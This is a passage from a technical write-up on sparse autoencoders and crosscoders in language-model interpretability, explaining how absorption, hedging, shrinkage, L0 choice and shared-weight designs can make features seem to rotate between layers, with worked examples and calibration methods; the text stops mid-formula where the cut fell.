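The analyst should choose the fragments by activation, because picking whichever latents bring the span closest to $p$ will hide real drift. Chanin and colleagues detect splits with a $k$-sparse probe, a classifier that reads only the $k$ most useful latents. For the letter L, going from one latent to two raised the probe's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. They treat an increase of more than 0.03 as a split. To test for drift, the analyst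 can train the probe to predict from the layer-10 latents whether the layer-8 French latent is active. They then add up the decoder directions of the selected latents, weighted by each latent's average activation on the tokens where the French latent is active, and compare the sum with $p$.

It also helps to run this comparison between a narrow and a wide dictionary, both trained on layer 8. If the general latent and its reassembled fragments have a cosine similarity of only 0.83 there, a cosine similarity of 0.83 between layers is not evidence of drift.

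Using the same width at both layers isn't enough, because layer 10 may contain more distinctions for the SAE to represent. There is also no width at which splitting stops, as Dorrell (2026) shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* for an idealised dictionary with an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of activations). If an activation is $p + c$, with $p$ and $c$ perpendicular and of length 1, two latents can reconstruct it with a total activation of 2, but a single latent pointing along $p + c$ needs only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. With enough latents, the dictionary with the lowest penalty therefore has a separate latent for every direction in which data points lie. To check for splitting, one can train SAEs of several widths at both layers and plot the angle against width. A turn that appears only when the layer-10 dictionary is wide is probably a split.

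### Absorption: a 45° turn with nothing moving

Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which a specific feature occurs only when a general one does. For example, the token "short" always starts with S. Let $p$ be the general direction and $c$ the specific one, again perpendicular and of length 1. Chanin and colleagues analyse a family of dictionaries that differ in a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

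| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| General | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| Specific | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

When the input is $p$, the general latent has activation 1 and the specific latent 0. When the input is $p + c$, the general latent has activation $1 - \delta$ and the specific latent 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)p + (c + \delta p) = p + c.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the total activation falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises. The sparsity penalty is therefore lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the general latent does not fire whenever $c$ is present. If the SAE keeps its decoder vectors at length 1, the specific latent has to fire at 1.41, so the total falls only to 1.41, but full absorption still gives the lowest penalty.

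The specific latent's cosine with $c$ is $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which is 0.71 under full absorption. If the SAE at layer 8 learns $c$ and the one at layer 10 learns $p + c$, the specific latent seems to turn by 45° although neither feature has moved.

Absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction at $p$, but like splitting, it can leave that latent without a match. If specific latents at layer 10 activate in place of the general latent on more than about half of its tokens, the general latent's activation similarity with the layer-8 latent falls below a cut-off of 0.7.

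Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on less tidy data and reported the activations. If reconstruction is nearly perfect, these activations determine the specific latent's direction. The table shows the ideal case, then two of their experiments.

| How the features occur | Specific latent on $p + c$ | General latent on $p + c$ | Specific latent's angle from $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ only with $p$, fixed strengths | 1.41 | 0 | 45° |
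| $c$ only with $p$, strength of $p$ varies | 1.27 | 0.22 | 38° |
| $c$ with $p$ 95% of the time, fixed strengths | 1.05 | 0.67 | 18° |

In the middle row, the specific latent lies at about (0.61, 0.79), with $p$ as the first axis. This is almost exactly where the absorbing "Paris" latent lay in the running example.

The tilts that Chanin and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B look much smaller. At layer 3, a latent for the token "short" had absorbed "starts with S", but its cosine with a probe for that feature was only 0.12, a tilt of 7°. Most absorbing latents had a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15. The "short" latent supplied as much of the S direction as the main S latent normally would because it fired about five times as strongly. In the toy example's terms, it contributed about $p + 5c$, where $c$ is its own direction, and that sum lies 11° from $c$. A latent that absorbed four perpendicular features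 the size of $p$ would tilt by 22°. I would suspect absorption first when an apparent turn is 10° or 20°, and look for something else as well when it is 53°.

Absorption biases a comparison between layers when it affects them differently. Chanin and colleagues found that the average absorption rate rose with dictionary width and sparsity but showed no obvious pattern by layer. However, the letters affected varied widely from one SAE to another. An average over thousands of latents may therefore be fairly safe from this bias if the SAEs have similar settings, but a claim about a single feature isn't.

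To check a particular feature, the analyst can compute how much of the general direction a specific latent supplies. If latent $l$ has activation $f_l$ and decoder direction $d_l$, and $x$ is the model's activation vector, the share is

$$\frac{f_l\,(d_l \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}.$$

Suppose $x \cdot p = 4$, the general latent is silent, and a specific latent whose cosine with $p$ is 0.12 fires at 25. The specific latent supplies $25 \times 0.12 = 3$ of the 4 units, so it has absorbed most of the general feature on that token. Chanin and colleagues propose this projection test as an alternative to their main test, which removes latents and measures the effect on the model's answer. The main test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then copied the first letter to the position where the model answers. The projection test works at every layer, which makes it more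 useful for studying drift.

The analyst can then estimate $p$ separately at each layer, subtract the $p$ component from the specific latent at both, and measure the angle again. In the toy example, $p + c$ becomes $c$, and the false 45° turn disappears. If the model's direction for the specific feature isn't perpendicular to $p$, the subtraction also removes part of the feature, so the analyst should report the angles from before and after the subtraction.

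### When the objective forces the mixing

Dorrell derives a condition that separates the feature pairs at risk from those an SAE can represent faithfully. For two latents with decoder directions $d_p$ and $d_c$, subtracting the mean from the second latent's activations and dividing by that mean gives rescaled activations that equal −1 whenever that latent is off. In an optimal dictionary, $-\cos(d_p, d_c)$ must lie within the range that these rescaled activations cover while the first latent is off.

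If $c$ occurs only with $p$, the latent for $c$ is always off when the latent for $p$ is off. The range shrinks to −1, so the cosine must be 1. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent unless they point the same way. Otherwise, it has to split "dog" into breeds or let "labrador" absorb it. If the two features occur independently and each is off at least half the time, the range runs from −1 to 1, so any angle is allowed.

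A single token on which $c$ occurs without $p$ can satisfy the condition, but the condition is necessary for correct directions, not sufficient. In the 95% experiment, $c$ sometimes occurred alone, and the specific latent still tilted by 18°. The condition also applies to an ideal dictionary without the limits of a real encoder. It is more useful for picking out features that need the absorption check than for ruling out absorption in them.

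Dorrell also tested a published SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On text like the SAE's training data, none of about 14 million pairs of latents broke the condition. When Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers, violations appeared and became more common with distance from layer 8. Some of these violations may occur only because the encoder is inaccurate on unfamiliar activations. But they also suggest that the relations between latents' firing change with depth. If so, a new SAE trained at another layer would learn different mixtures.

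### Hedging: features that have no latent of their own

Narrow dictionaries have a different problem, called hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an SAE has a latent for one feature but none for a correlated one, it mixes some of the missing feature into the latent it has. Hedging comes from the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty and, unlike absorption, affects the general latent's decoder.

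Suppose $p$ occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with $c$ on 10%, and the SAE has a single latent with the same unit vector $w$ as encoder and decoder. Its squared error on an input $x$ is $\|x\|^2 - (w \cdot x)^2$, so without a sparsity penalty the best $w$ maximises the average of $(w \cdot x)^2$. That is the leading eigenvector of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

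which lies 17° from $p$ on the side of $c$. If $p$ occurs alone on 10% of tokens and with $c$ on 30%, the tilt is 40°. In their own loss curves for these two cases, Chanin and colleagues found that the minimum lay between $p$ and $p + c$ both times, and that a sparsity penalty didn't move it.

Both layers process the same text, so features such as French and legal language co-occur equally often at layers 8 and 10, but the model can represent each more strongly at one layer than at the other. If $c$ doubles in strength while $p$ stays the same, the tilt in the first case grows from 17° to 45°, so the latent seems to turn by 28°. If the model doesn't represent $c$ at all until layer 9, the latent seems to turn by 17° when $c$ arrives. In Dorrell's theory, too, an optimal dictionary must mix a missing child feature into its parent's latent, even if the two are perpendicular.

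Negative correlations also change a latent's direction. When Chanin and colleagues made $c$ less likely in the presence of $p$, the latent for $p$ gained a negative component of $c$, which turned it away from $c$.

They measured hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary, then training both the expanded dictionary and the original for the same number of additional tokens. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the part that a new latent now covers. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they tried widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging was far worse at 4,096 and below, but still present at the largest width. In one case, an older latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use to link CSS files, lost a component that a new latent for CSS files now covered.

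The same procedure makes a good control for drift. The analyst adds latents at both layers and checks whether the French latent's direction differs from that of a copy trained without them. If it differs by 20° at layer 10, the original direction there wasn't reliable enough to support a claim that the latent turned 35° between the layers.

Absorption gets worse in wide dictionaries and hedging gets worse in narrow ones, so no single width avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested groups of latents to each reconstruct the input on their own, reduce absorption, but their small inner groups hedge more. Chanin and colleagues were able to balance the two by giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly correct latents, though they doubt that one weight suits every feature.

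### Setting the wrong number of active latents

Changing L0, the average number of latents active per token, can alone rotate the directions a dictionary learns. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) simulated 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average, and trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. Only the SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the right directions. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in correlated features.

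The mixing lowers the loss. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum, so training moves away from it. When they started one small SAE at the true solution, its latents still became mixtures.

This complicates the advice to compare SAEs with equal sparsity. If layer 8 has 40 active features per token and layer 10 has 70, an L0 of 40 is right for layer 8 but too low for layer 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing L0 by the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions in the same dictionary. Mixing correlated features into many latents makes those latents more alike, and in the toy model the average was lowest at the true L0. An analyst can choose L0 this way at each layer, then repeat the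 drift measurement with somewhat lower and higher values. It's better to err on the high side, because many latents were still correct when L0 was too high.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs with 128 latents on a toy model that represented 22 features in 8 dimensions. A TopK SAE with 4 active latents learned a direction with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to each of the 22 features. With 13 active latents, the SAE matched only 11% of the features this closely, about what 128 random directions in 8 dimensions would achieve. Comparing the two dictionaries would suggest enormous drift, even though the activations were the same.

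### Shrinkage changes the size of an isolated feature but not its direction

Suppose a feature has strength $x$ and its latent has activation $f$. With an L1 penalty, the loss is

$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda f.$$

Setting the derivative, $-2(x-f) + \lambda$, to zero gives $f = x - \lambda/2$, or $f = 0$ if $x$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a strength of 2 becomes 1.8, a strength of 0.4 becomes 0.2, and a strength of 0.2 becomes 0. Every activation that stays above zero loses the same amount, so weak ones lose a larger fraction of their strength.

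Now let the latent's decoder direction be off by an angle $\theta$. The best activation is $x\cos\theta - \lambda/2$, and the loss becomes

$$x^2 - \left(x\cos\theta - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2,$$

which is smallest when $\theta = 0$. For a feature that occurs on its own, shrinkage therefore doesn't affect the learned direction.

Correlated features change this. Suppose $c$ occurs together with $p$ on a share $b$ of tokens and alone on a share $e$, both features have strength 1, and the general latent stays at $p$. Tilting the specific latent by a small angle $\theta$ towards $p$ saves about $\lambda b\theta$ in the penalty, since the general latent can then fire less. It costs about $e\theta^2$ in reconstruction when $c$ occurs alone. The two balance at

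$$\theta \approx \frac{\lambda b}{2e}.$$

When $\lambda = 0.1$ and $c$ is four times as likely to occur with $p$ as without it, the tilt is about 0.2 radians, or 11°. If $c$ never occurs alone, nothing opposes the tilt and absorption is complete.

The tilt is also inversely proportional to the strength of the features. If activations at layer 10 are three times as long as at layer 8, the same $\lambda$ tilts a layer-10 latent by only about 4°, and the difference of 7° looks like drift. Scaling both layers' activations to the same typical length before training avoids this.

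There are two simple ways to measure shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) finds the factor by which the SAE's reconstructions would need to grow to minimize error, and takes its inverse. The inverse was below 1 for ordinary SAEs, fell further as $\lambda$ rose, and was about 1 for gated SAEs, which separate the choice of active latents from the estimate of their strength. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) keeps the same latents active but refits their activations for the best reconstruction. Refitting raised activations on average in ReLU SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs. When Bal repeated the test on the toy model, activations rose by 22.5% with an L1 penalty and fell by 0.05% with TopK.

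TopK and JumpReLU SAEs largely avoid shrinkage, because TopK has no L1 penalty and JumpReLU leaves activations above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. But both still favor firing one latent where two would be more faithful. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a toy BatchTopK SAE, which picks the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, and in the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope. *Sparse but Wrong* reports mixing at a low L0 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. In Gemma, BatchTopK SAEs seemed to hedge more than L1 SAEs, possibly because an L1 penalty discourages mixing in positively correlated features. Changing the activation function therefore makes lengths more trustworthy, but not angles.

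### Features that seem to exist on one side only

Shrinkage can be severe enough to erase a feature from part of a dictionary. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studies this in crosscoders trained on the Gemma 2 2B base model and the chat model made from it. Each latent has one decoder vector per model. Earlier work had taken a near-zero base vector as a sign that chat training introduced the latent's concept.

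The penalty in these crosscoders is the activation times the sum of the two decoder lengths, $a + b$. If the activation is fixed at 1, the one-latent formula applies to each length separately. With $\lambda = 0.4$, true contributions of 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model become 0.8 and 0. Minder and colleagues call the loss of the base model's contribution complete shrinkage. An ordinary SAE trained on the two vectors joined end to end would penalise $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ instead, and this penalty would push less on the shorter vector as that vector approached zero.

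They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two latents, one for each model. The L1 penalty is the same as for a single shared latent, so it doesn't discourage decoupling. BatchTopK does, because the two latents count as two toward its limit on active latents.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For a latent with activations $f_i$ and chat direction $d$, they find the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's chat contribution that best fits some target vectors $y_i$:

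$$\beta = \frac{d \cdot \sum_i f_i\, y_i}{\|d\|^2 \sum_i f_i^2}.$$

The test for complete shrinkage sets $y_i$ to the part of the activation that the other latents don't reconstruct. The test for decoupling sets $y_i$ to the reconstruction. Each test computes $\beta$ for both models and divides the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the concept is largely missing from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both.

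The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most failed the test. For some, the ratio for complete shrinkage reached about 0.5. The crosscoder also had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine above 0.9, although 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so not all of them were one concept split in two. In a BatchTopK crosscoder, most of the latents that looked exclusive to the chat model really were.

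Minder and colleagues supported this with an intervention. They added chat-specific latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. They ranked latents by the difference between their decoder lengths. With BatchTopK, adding the top half of the ranking closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens of a response, while adding the bottom half closed only 6%. With L1, the bottom half closed more of the gap than the top half.

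The same penalty can make a feature seem to be born or to die between two layers, so decoder length alone is poor evidence of either. The test must be changed before it can be used across layers, because it measures the feature only along $d$. That is reasonable for two versions of one model at the same layer. But suppose the feature contributes (0.3, 0) at layer 8 for each unit of activation, and its direction at layer 10 is (0.6, 0.8). Then $\beta$ is 0.18, which understates the contribution's size of 0.3. If the feature had turned by 90°, $\beta$ would be 0 and the feature would look absent.

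A simple fix is to fit a whole vector:

$$v = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, y_i}{\sum_i f_i^2}.$$

Here $v = (0.3, 0)$, which gives the feature's size at layer 8 and its angle of 53° to the layer-10 direction. This vector also includes anything else the dictionary failed to reconstruct on the same tokens, so it should be stable on held-out text and much longer than the vector computed from shuffled activations. The search for decoupled pairs across layers should also use activations instead of cosines. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that now fires in different places, and the adapted version can't either.

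### Calibrating with planted features

These errors interact, and no formula covers them all. The most direct way to measure how much false drift a procedure produces is to run it on synthetic activations with known directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide a generator in *SynthSAEBench* that can serve as a starting point. Each artificial activation is a sum of feature directions $d_i$ multiplied by strengths $s_i$, most of which are zero. The user sets how often each feature occurs, which features tend to occur together, and which occur only when a parent feature does. The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which 10,880 belong to hierarchies and about 34 are active at once. None of the SAEs tested in the paper recovered the features perfectly, even though the data were designed to fit the assumptions behind SAEs.

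To simulate two layers, the analyst draws one set of strengths and uses it with two sets of directions:

$$x_8 = \sum_i s_i\, d_i, \qquad x_{10} = \sum_i s_i\, d_i'.$$

Sharing the strengths makes the artificial tokens correspond, so the analyst can match latents by activation, as on real data. In the first run, the analyst sets $d_i' = d_i$ and gives both SAEs the same settings to measure random noise. Next, the analyst changes only the L0 or the penalty at layer 10. In another run, the analyst changes only the strength of the child features at that layer, or how often they occur with their parents. The feature directions are still identical, so any rotation beyond the noise is false drift.

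The analyst then plants a known turn $\varphi$ in some features by setting

$$d_i' = \cos\varphi\; d_i + \sin\varphi\; e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is a random unit vector perpendicular to $d_i$, and records how much of the turn the procedure recovers. It's worth planting several angles, because the error isn't a constant that can simply be subtracted. The table gives exact results for a specific feature $c$ that always occurs with $p$, if $c$ turns away from both $p$ and its old direction and there is no noise.

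| Planted turn | No absorption | Full absorption at both layers | Full absorption at layer 10 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0° | 45° |
| 53° | 53° | 37° | 65° |
| 90° | 90° | 60° | 90° |

Absorption at only one layer produces apparent drift even when the feature hasn't turned. When it happens at both layers, the shared component $p$ makes the two latents more similar, which hides some of the real drift. A measured angle of 45° could therefore mean no turn in the first case or a turn of about 65° in the second.

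The analyst should record when each latent fires as well as its direction. Bal found planted features for which a latent pointed in almost exactly the right direction, with a cosine as high as 0.9998, but never fired when the feature was present. This happened to 2 of 22 features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a poor one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a suitable score, which pairs each latent with the planted feature whose activations correlate best with its own, then uses F1 to measure how closely the latent's firing matches the feature's presence.

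The simulation's firing rates, co-occurrence, vector lengths and L0 should resemble those measured at the two real layers. Even then, the simulated features are linear by construction, and the model's own features may not be. A procedure that reports false drift on such easy data will probably do worse on a real model.

Suppose the French latent's measured turn is 35° after correcting for noise. If planted features with similar firing rates and parents appear to turn by 0° to 15° when their true directions are fixed, the SAEs' known errors are unlikely to explain the result. If they appear to turn by anywhere from 0° to 40°, the dictionaries alone could produce the 35° turn.

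## Dictionaries trained on several layers at once

Much false drift arises because analysts train a separate SAE for each layer and then have to pair the latents. Training one dictionary on several layers removes the pairing step, since latent 500 at layer 8 is also latent 500 at layer 10. But the analyst then has to assume that something about each latent stays constant across layers, either its direction (in a multi-layer SAE) or its activation (in a crosscoder).

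### One direction for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), Lawson, Farnik and colleagues trained a single SAE on the residual stream vectors from every layer of a model, treating each layer's vector for a token as a separate training example. Each latent has one direction for all layers, as in Yun and colleagues' dictionary.

Drift can therefore appear only as a switch from one latent to another. If the French feature moves from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), one latent switches off and another switches on. Smaller rotations may not show up at all. With latents at 0° and 53°, a rotating feature stays closer to the first latent until it has moved about 27°, and until then the first latent's activation weakens only slightly.

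Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on for the rest of the network. Across 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on any single token a latent was usually active at only one. They measured this by treating a latent's activations as a probability distribution over layers and computing its variance. A latent that fires only at layer 8 on one token and only at layer 10 on another has a variance of 0 on each token but 1 over both. For a typical latent, the variance over all tokens was 54% to 88% of the total for all latents, while the variance on a single token was only about 1% to 10% of that latent's variance over all tokens.

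This could mean that features drift so quickly that each layer needs a new latent, and Lawson and colleagues call representation drift a significant obstacle to using SAEs. But by default the SAE keeps only the 32 largest activations per vector, so a latent can drop out because the activations of other latents have grown. The feature itself may also have disappeared, since attention keeps bringing new information to each position.

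A shared change of coordinates doesn't seem to be the main cause. Lawson and colleagues repeated the analysis after passing each layer's vectors through a tuned lens, a trained affine map from that layer's residual stream to the final layer's. If the layers had differed mainly by such a map, latents should have stayed active across many more layers. The variance on single tokens rose, but the overall pattern was similar.

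They had begun with a design that joined the vectors from all layers end to end and described them with one set of activations. They dropped it partly because a token's early layers mostly represent the token itself, while later layers may represent complex properties of the context. It wasn't clear to them that one set of activations should describe both.

### One activation and a direction for each layer

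A crosscoder makes the assumption that Lawson and colleagues doubted. If $a^l(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $l$, the crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\, a^l(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^l(x) = W^l_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^l_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder adds up evidence from all the layers to get one activation $f_i$ for each latent. The vector $W^l_{\text{dec},i}$ is latent $i$'s direction at layer $l$. Training minimises

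$$\sum_l \|a^l(x) - \hat a^l(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_l \|W^l_{\text{dec},i}\|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Because the penalty adds up the decoder lengths layer by layer, the loss is comparable to the total loss of separate SAEs.

The decoder lengths let a feature be stronger at one layer than at another, but the ratio has to be the same on every token. One latent can't represent the French feature if it disappears by layer 10 on half of the French tokens and remains on the rest.

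Lindsey and colleagues scaled the activations of each layer of an 18-layer model separately, trained a crosscoder on all the layers, and compared it with 18 SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers share a lot of structure. Most latents' decoder vectors were longest at one layer and shorter on either side, often shrinking gradually.

Lindsey and colleagues then reported what seems to be the first evidence of drift from a crosscoder. Most latents' directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they still changed substantially, even between layers where the decoder vectors stayed long. One latent had a fairly stable direction wherever its decoder vector was long, while another persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. They called the work preliminary and asked readers to treat it like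 results presented at a lab meeting.

Feature directions can change substantially across layers and still be far more similar than chance. If every feature turned by 29° per layer, as in Oskin's models, and each turn were in an unrelated plane, directions five layers apart would still have a cosine of about 0.51. A rotation shared by all features could therefore fit the same description.

Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on a single MLP. Its encoder reads only the residual stream before the MLP, and its decoders reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. Some latents had long decoder vectors only for the stream before the MLP, some only for the MLP's output, and some had substantial vectors for both. For the shared latents, the two directions were positively related on average, but weakly and with a lot of variation. They inferred that MLPs pass on many features without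 modifying them nonlinearly, but along a different direction, which may explain why feature directions drift.

The relay case in the running example fits this description. The stream holds (1, 0) and the MLP writes (0, 1.33), so the MLP's output accounts for 57% of the two decoder lengths combined. Lindsey and colleagues counted latents as shared if this figure was between 30% and 70%. Over that range, a perpendicular write would turn the feature in the stream by 23° to 67°, if both sets of activations are on the same scale. If the experimenters scaled the two separately and the MLP's output was much shorter than the stream before scaling, the turn would be smaller.

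The experiment shows that one activation predicts both vectors, but it would take an ablation to determine whether the MLP relayed the French feature or computed it again.

### What a crosscoder's decoder direction measures

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a crosscoder latent can capture patterns that persist through layers or vary across them. But a latent's direction can also vary across layers because a new, correlated feature has appeared, even if the model's original feature has kept its direction.

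To see why, suppose a latent has activation $z$ on each token, and hold these activations fixed. Ignoring the penalty and the other latents, the decoder vector $w$ at layer $l$ minimises the average of $\|a^l - z w\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\operatorname{avg}(z\,a^l)}{\operatorname{avg}(z^2)}.$$

This is a regression coefficient, the best linear prediction of the layer's activations for each unit of $z$. Now suppose that layer $l$ contains the French feature in its old direction $g$, plus a new feature of strength $y$ in direction $h$:

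$$a^l = z\,g + y\,h, \qquad y = \beta z + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is variation unrelated to $z$, so that $\operatorname{avg}(z\varepsilon) = 0$. Substituting this into the formula for $w$ gives

$$w = g + \beta h.$$

If $g$ and $h$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine between $w$ and $g$ is $1/\sqrt{1+\beta^2}$. With $\beta = 1$ the cosine is 0.71, so $g$ appears to turn by 45° although it never moved. With $\beta = 1.33$ it is 0.60, which reproduces the whole 53° turn of the French latent.

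The unrelated variation $\varepsilon$ has dropped out, so the two features needn't be closely tied. For example, $h$ might represent a prediction that the next word has an accent. If it appears with strength 2 on half of the French tokens, where $z = 1$, and never on other text, then $\beta = 1$. The French latent seems to turn by 45°, even though half of the French tokens contain nothing along $h$. If the feature were equally common in other text, the decoder's bias would absorb its average and $\beta$ would be 0. (The difference between French and non-French averages, $\delta$, is this same regression with a yes-or-no label in place of $z$.)

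Chanin and colleagues observed nearly this amount of mixing in one of their hedging experiments. The second feature was present on a fifth of the tokens that had the first and on no others, so the regression predicts that a single latent mixes in 0.2 units of the second feature for each unit of the first. They measured about 0.25. The excess makes sense because the latent activates more strongly when both features are present, which gives those tokens more weight.

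Adding a latent for the new feature can solve the problem. With several latents, each decoder vector describes what its latent predicts with the other activations held fixed, so if the new latent tracks $y$ accurately, the French latent's decoder vector is $g$. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with one latent for each of two merely correlated features, it recovered both correctly.

If the new feature always accompanies French in the same proportion, the sparsity penalty favours merging the two into a single latent along $g + \beta h$, much as it does in absorption, however wide the dictionary is.

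*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates a similar effect in a toy model whose computation is fully known. A cross-layer transcoder is related to the crosscoder, but each of its latents reads the stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The toy model computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. Its first layer computes the parts needed for the two XORs, and its second layer combines them into the answer. With enough sparsity pressure, the trained transcoder reconstructed every output perfectly without ever activating a second-layer latent, because its first-layer latents wrote the answer through their second-layer decoder vectors.

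Those decoder vectors alone would suggest that the early features had changed direction, but the second layer had actually computed a new feature from them. According to the paper, this happens because an extra decoder vector adds little to the penalty once a latent is active. Its transcoder penalises the length of a latent's concatenated decoder vectors, so adding a second vector of length 1 raises the penalty from 1 to only 1.41. Lindsey and colleagues' penalty would rise from 1 to 2, which makes reusing a latent in this way less attractive.

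Measurements on individual tokens can help distinguish a feature that has turned from a new feature. The analyst subtracts what the other latents explain from each French token's activation, then measures how far the remainder extends along the part of the layer-10 direction that is perpendicular to the layer-8 direction. If the feature has turned, this amount should be roughly proportional to $z$. In the example with accented words, it is 2 on half of the tokens and 0 on the other half, although the fitted value is 1. Other features may also write along that direction, so the analyst should compare the spread with that on non-French text. If the new component follows $z$ exactly, the analyst can't tell the two cases apart this way and needs an intervention.

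### Long decoder vectors at layers the activation ignores

The derivation took the activations as given. In a trained crosscoder, an encoder computes them, and it can read every layer but may not use them all. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested how many layers the encoder uses. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B.

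They gave each latent a score $s_l$ at every layer and computed its coherence,

$$c = \frac{\sum_l s_l}{\max_l s_l},$$

which runs from 1, when one layer has all of the score, to 8, when all eight layers have the same score. For norm coherence, $s_l$ is the length of the latent's decoder vector at layer $l$. For functional coherence, it is the average relative change in the latent's activation when the experimenter replaces layer $l$'s input to the crosscoder with zeros. Suppose that zeroing one layer changes a latent's activation by 80%, zeroing another changes it by 40%, and zeroing each of the other six changes it by 5%. The functional coherence is then 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9.

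In Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence only about 2. A typical latent had decoder vectors of similar length at nearly all eight layers, but its activation depended on about two of those layers.

A latent can have a long decoder vector at layer 8 even if its activation doesn't depend on layer 8. Suppose a French latent gets its activation almost entirely from layers 12 and 13. Its layer-8 direction is then whatever at layer 8 best predicts the later signal, perhaps a mixture of accents and function words. The change in direction between layers 8 and 12 would reflect how the model builds the French feature rather than drift in a feature that already existed.

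Low functional coherence doesn't prove that the feature is missing from the other layers. If all eight layers carry the same French signal, the encoder may use only one of them. Zeroing a layer also gives the encoder an unusual input, which can push a latent below its activation cut-off and so count as a 100% change. The score therefore shows which layers the crosscoder uses, and these may be a small part of the layers that carry the information. To claim that one latent drifts between two layers, the analyst should report that latent's own scores at both and check that a classifier reading only the earlier layer can predict when the latent fires.

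Demou and colleagues attribute the low functional coherence to two gaps in the standard design. The encoder and decoder have independent weights at each layer, so nothing ties a latent's behaviour at one layer to its behaviour at another. The loss also doesn't penalise a latent for depending on a single layer.

Their alternative, the fmxcoder, addresses both. It uses low-rank tensor factorisation to build the weights for all layers from a smaller set of shared factors. During training, it also masks each layer's input with a probability of 5%, independently for each token, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct the masked layer. A latent that depends on a single layer then fails whenever that layer is masked.

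Factorisation alone left functional coherence at about 2, and adding masking roughly doubled it. Masking without factorisation didn't produce this gain. Both versions of the fmxcoder reconstructed activations with 25% to 50% lower squared error than a standard crosscoder with about the same number of parameters. The table shows how well the single best latent classified text, as an average F1 score over six tasks.

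| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

In Gemma 2 2B, a language model also judged 3,319 latents in the masked fmxcoder to have a clear meaning, compared with 405 in the standard crosscoder. The masked latents with the highest functional coherence responded to concepts such as US states or supernatural beings, while those with the lowest coherence responded to digits and punctuation. Demou and colleagues trained each version only once per model, so part of these differences could come from the random seed, but the improvement over the standard crosscoder appears in all four models.

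### Whether the remedy smooths away real drift

Demou and colleagues measured how latents depend on layers but not how their directions change from layer to layer, so it isn't clear that an fmxcoder gives more accurate angles between those directions. Sharing weights between layers could hide a change in direction.

The simpler of their two factorisations shows how. It writes latent $i$'s direction at layer $l$ as

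$$d_{i,l} = \sum_r u_{ir}\, v_{lr}\, w_r,$$

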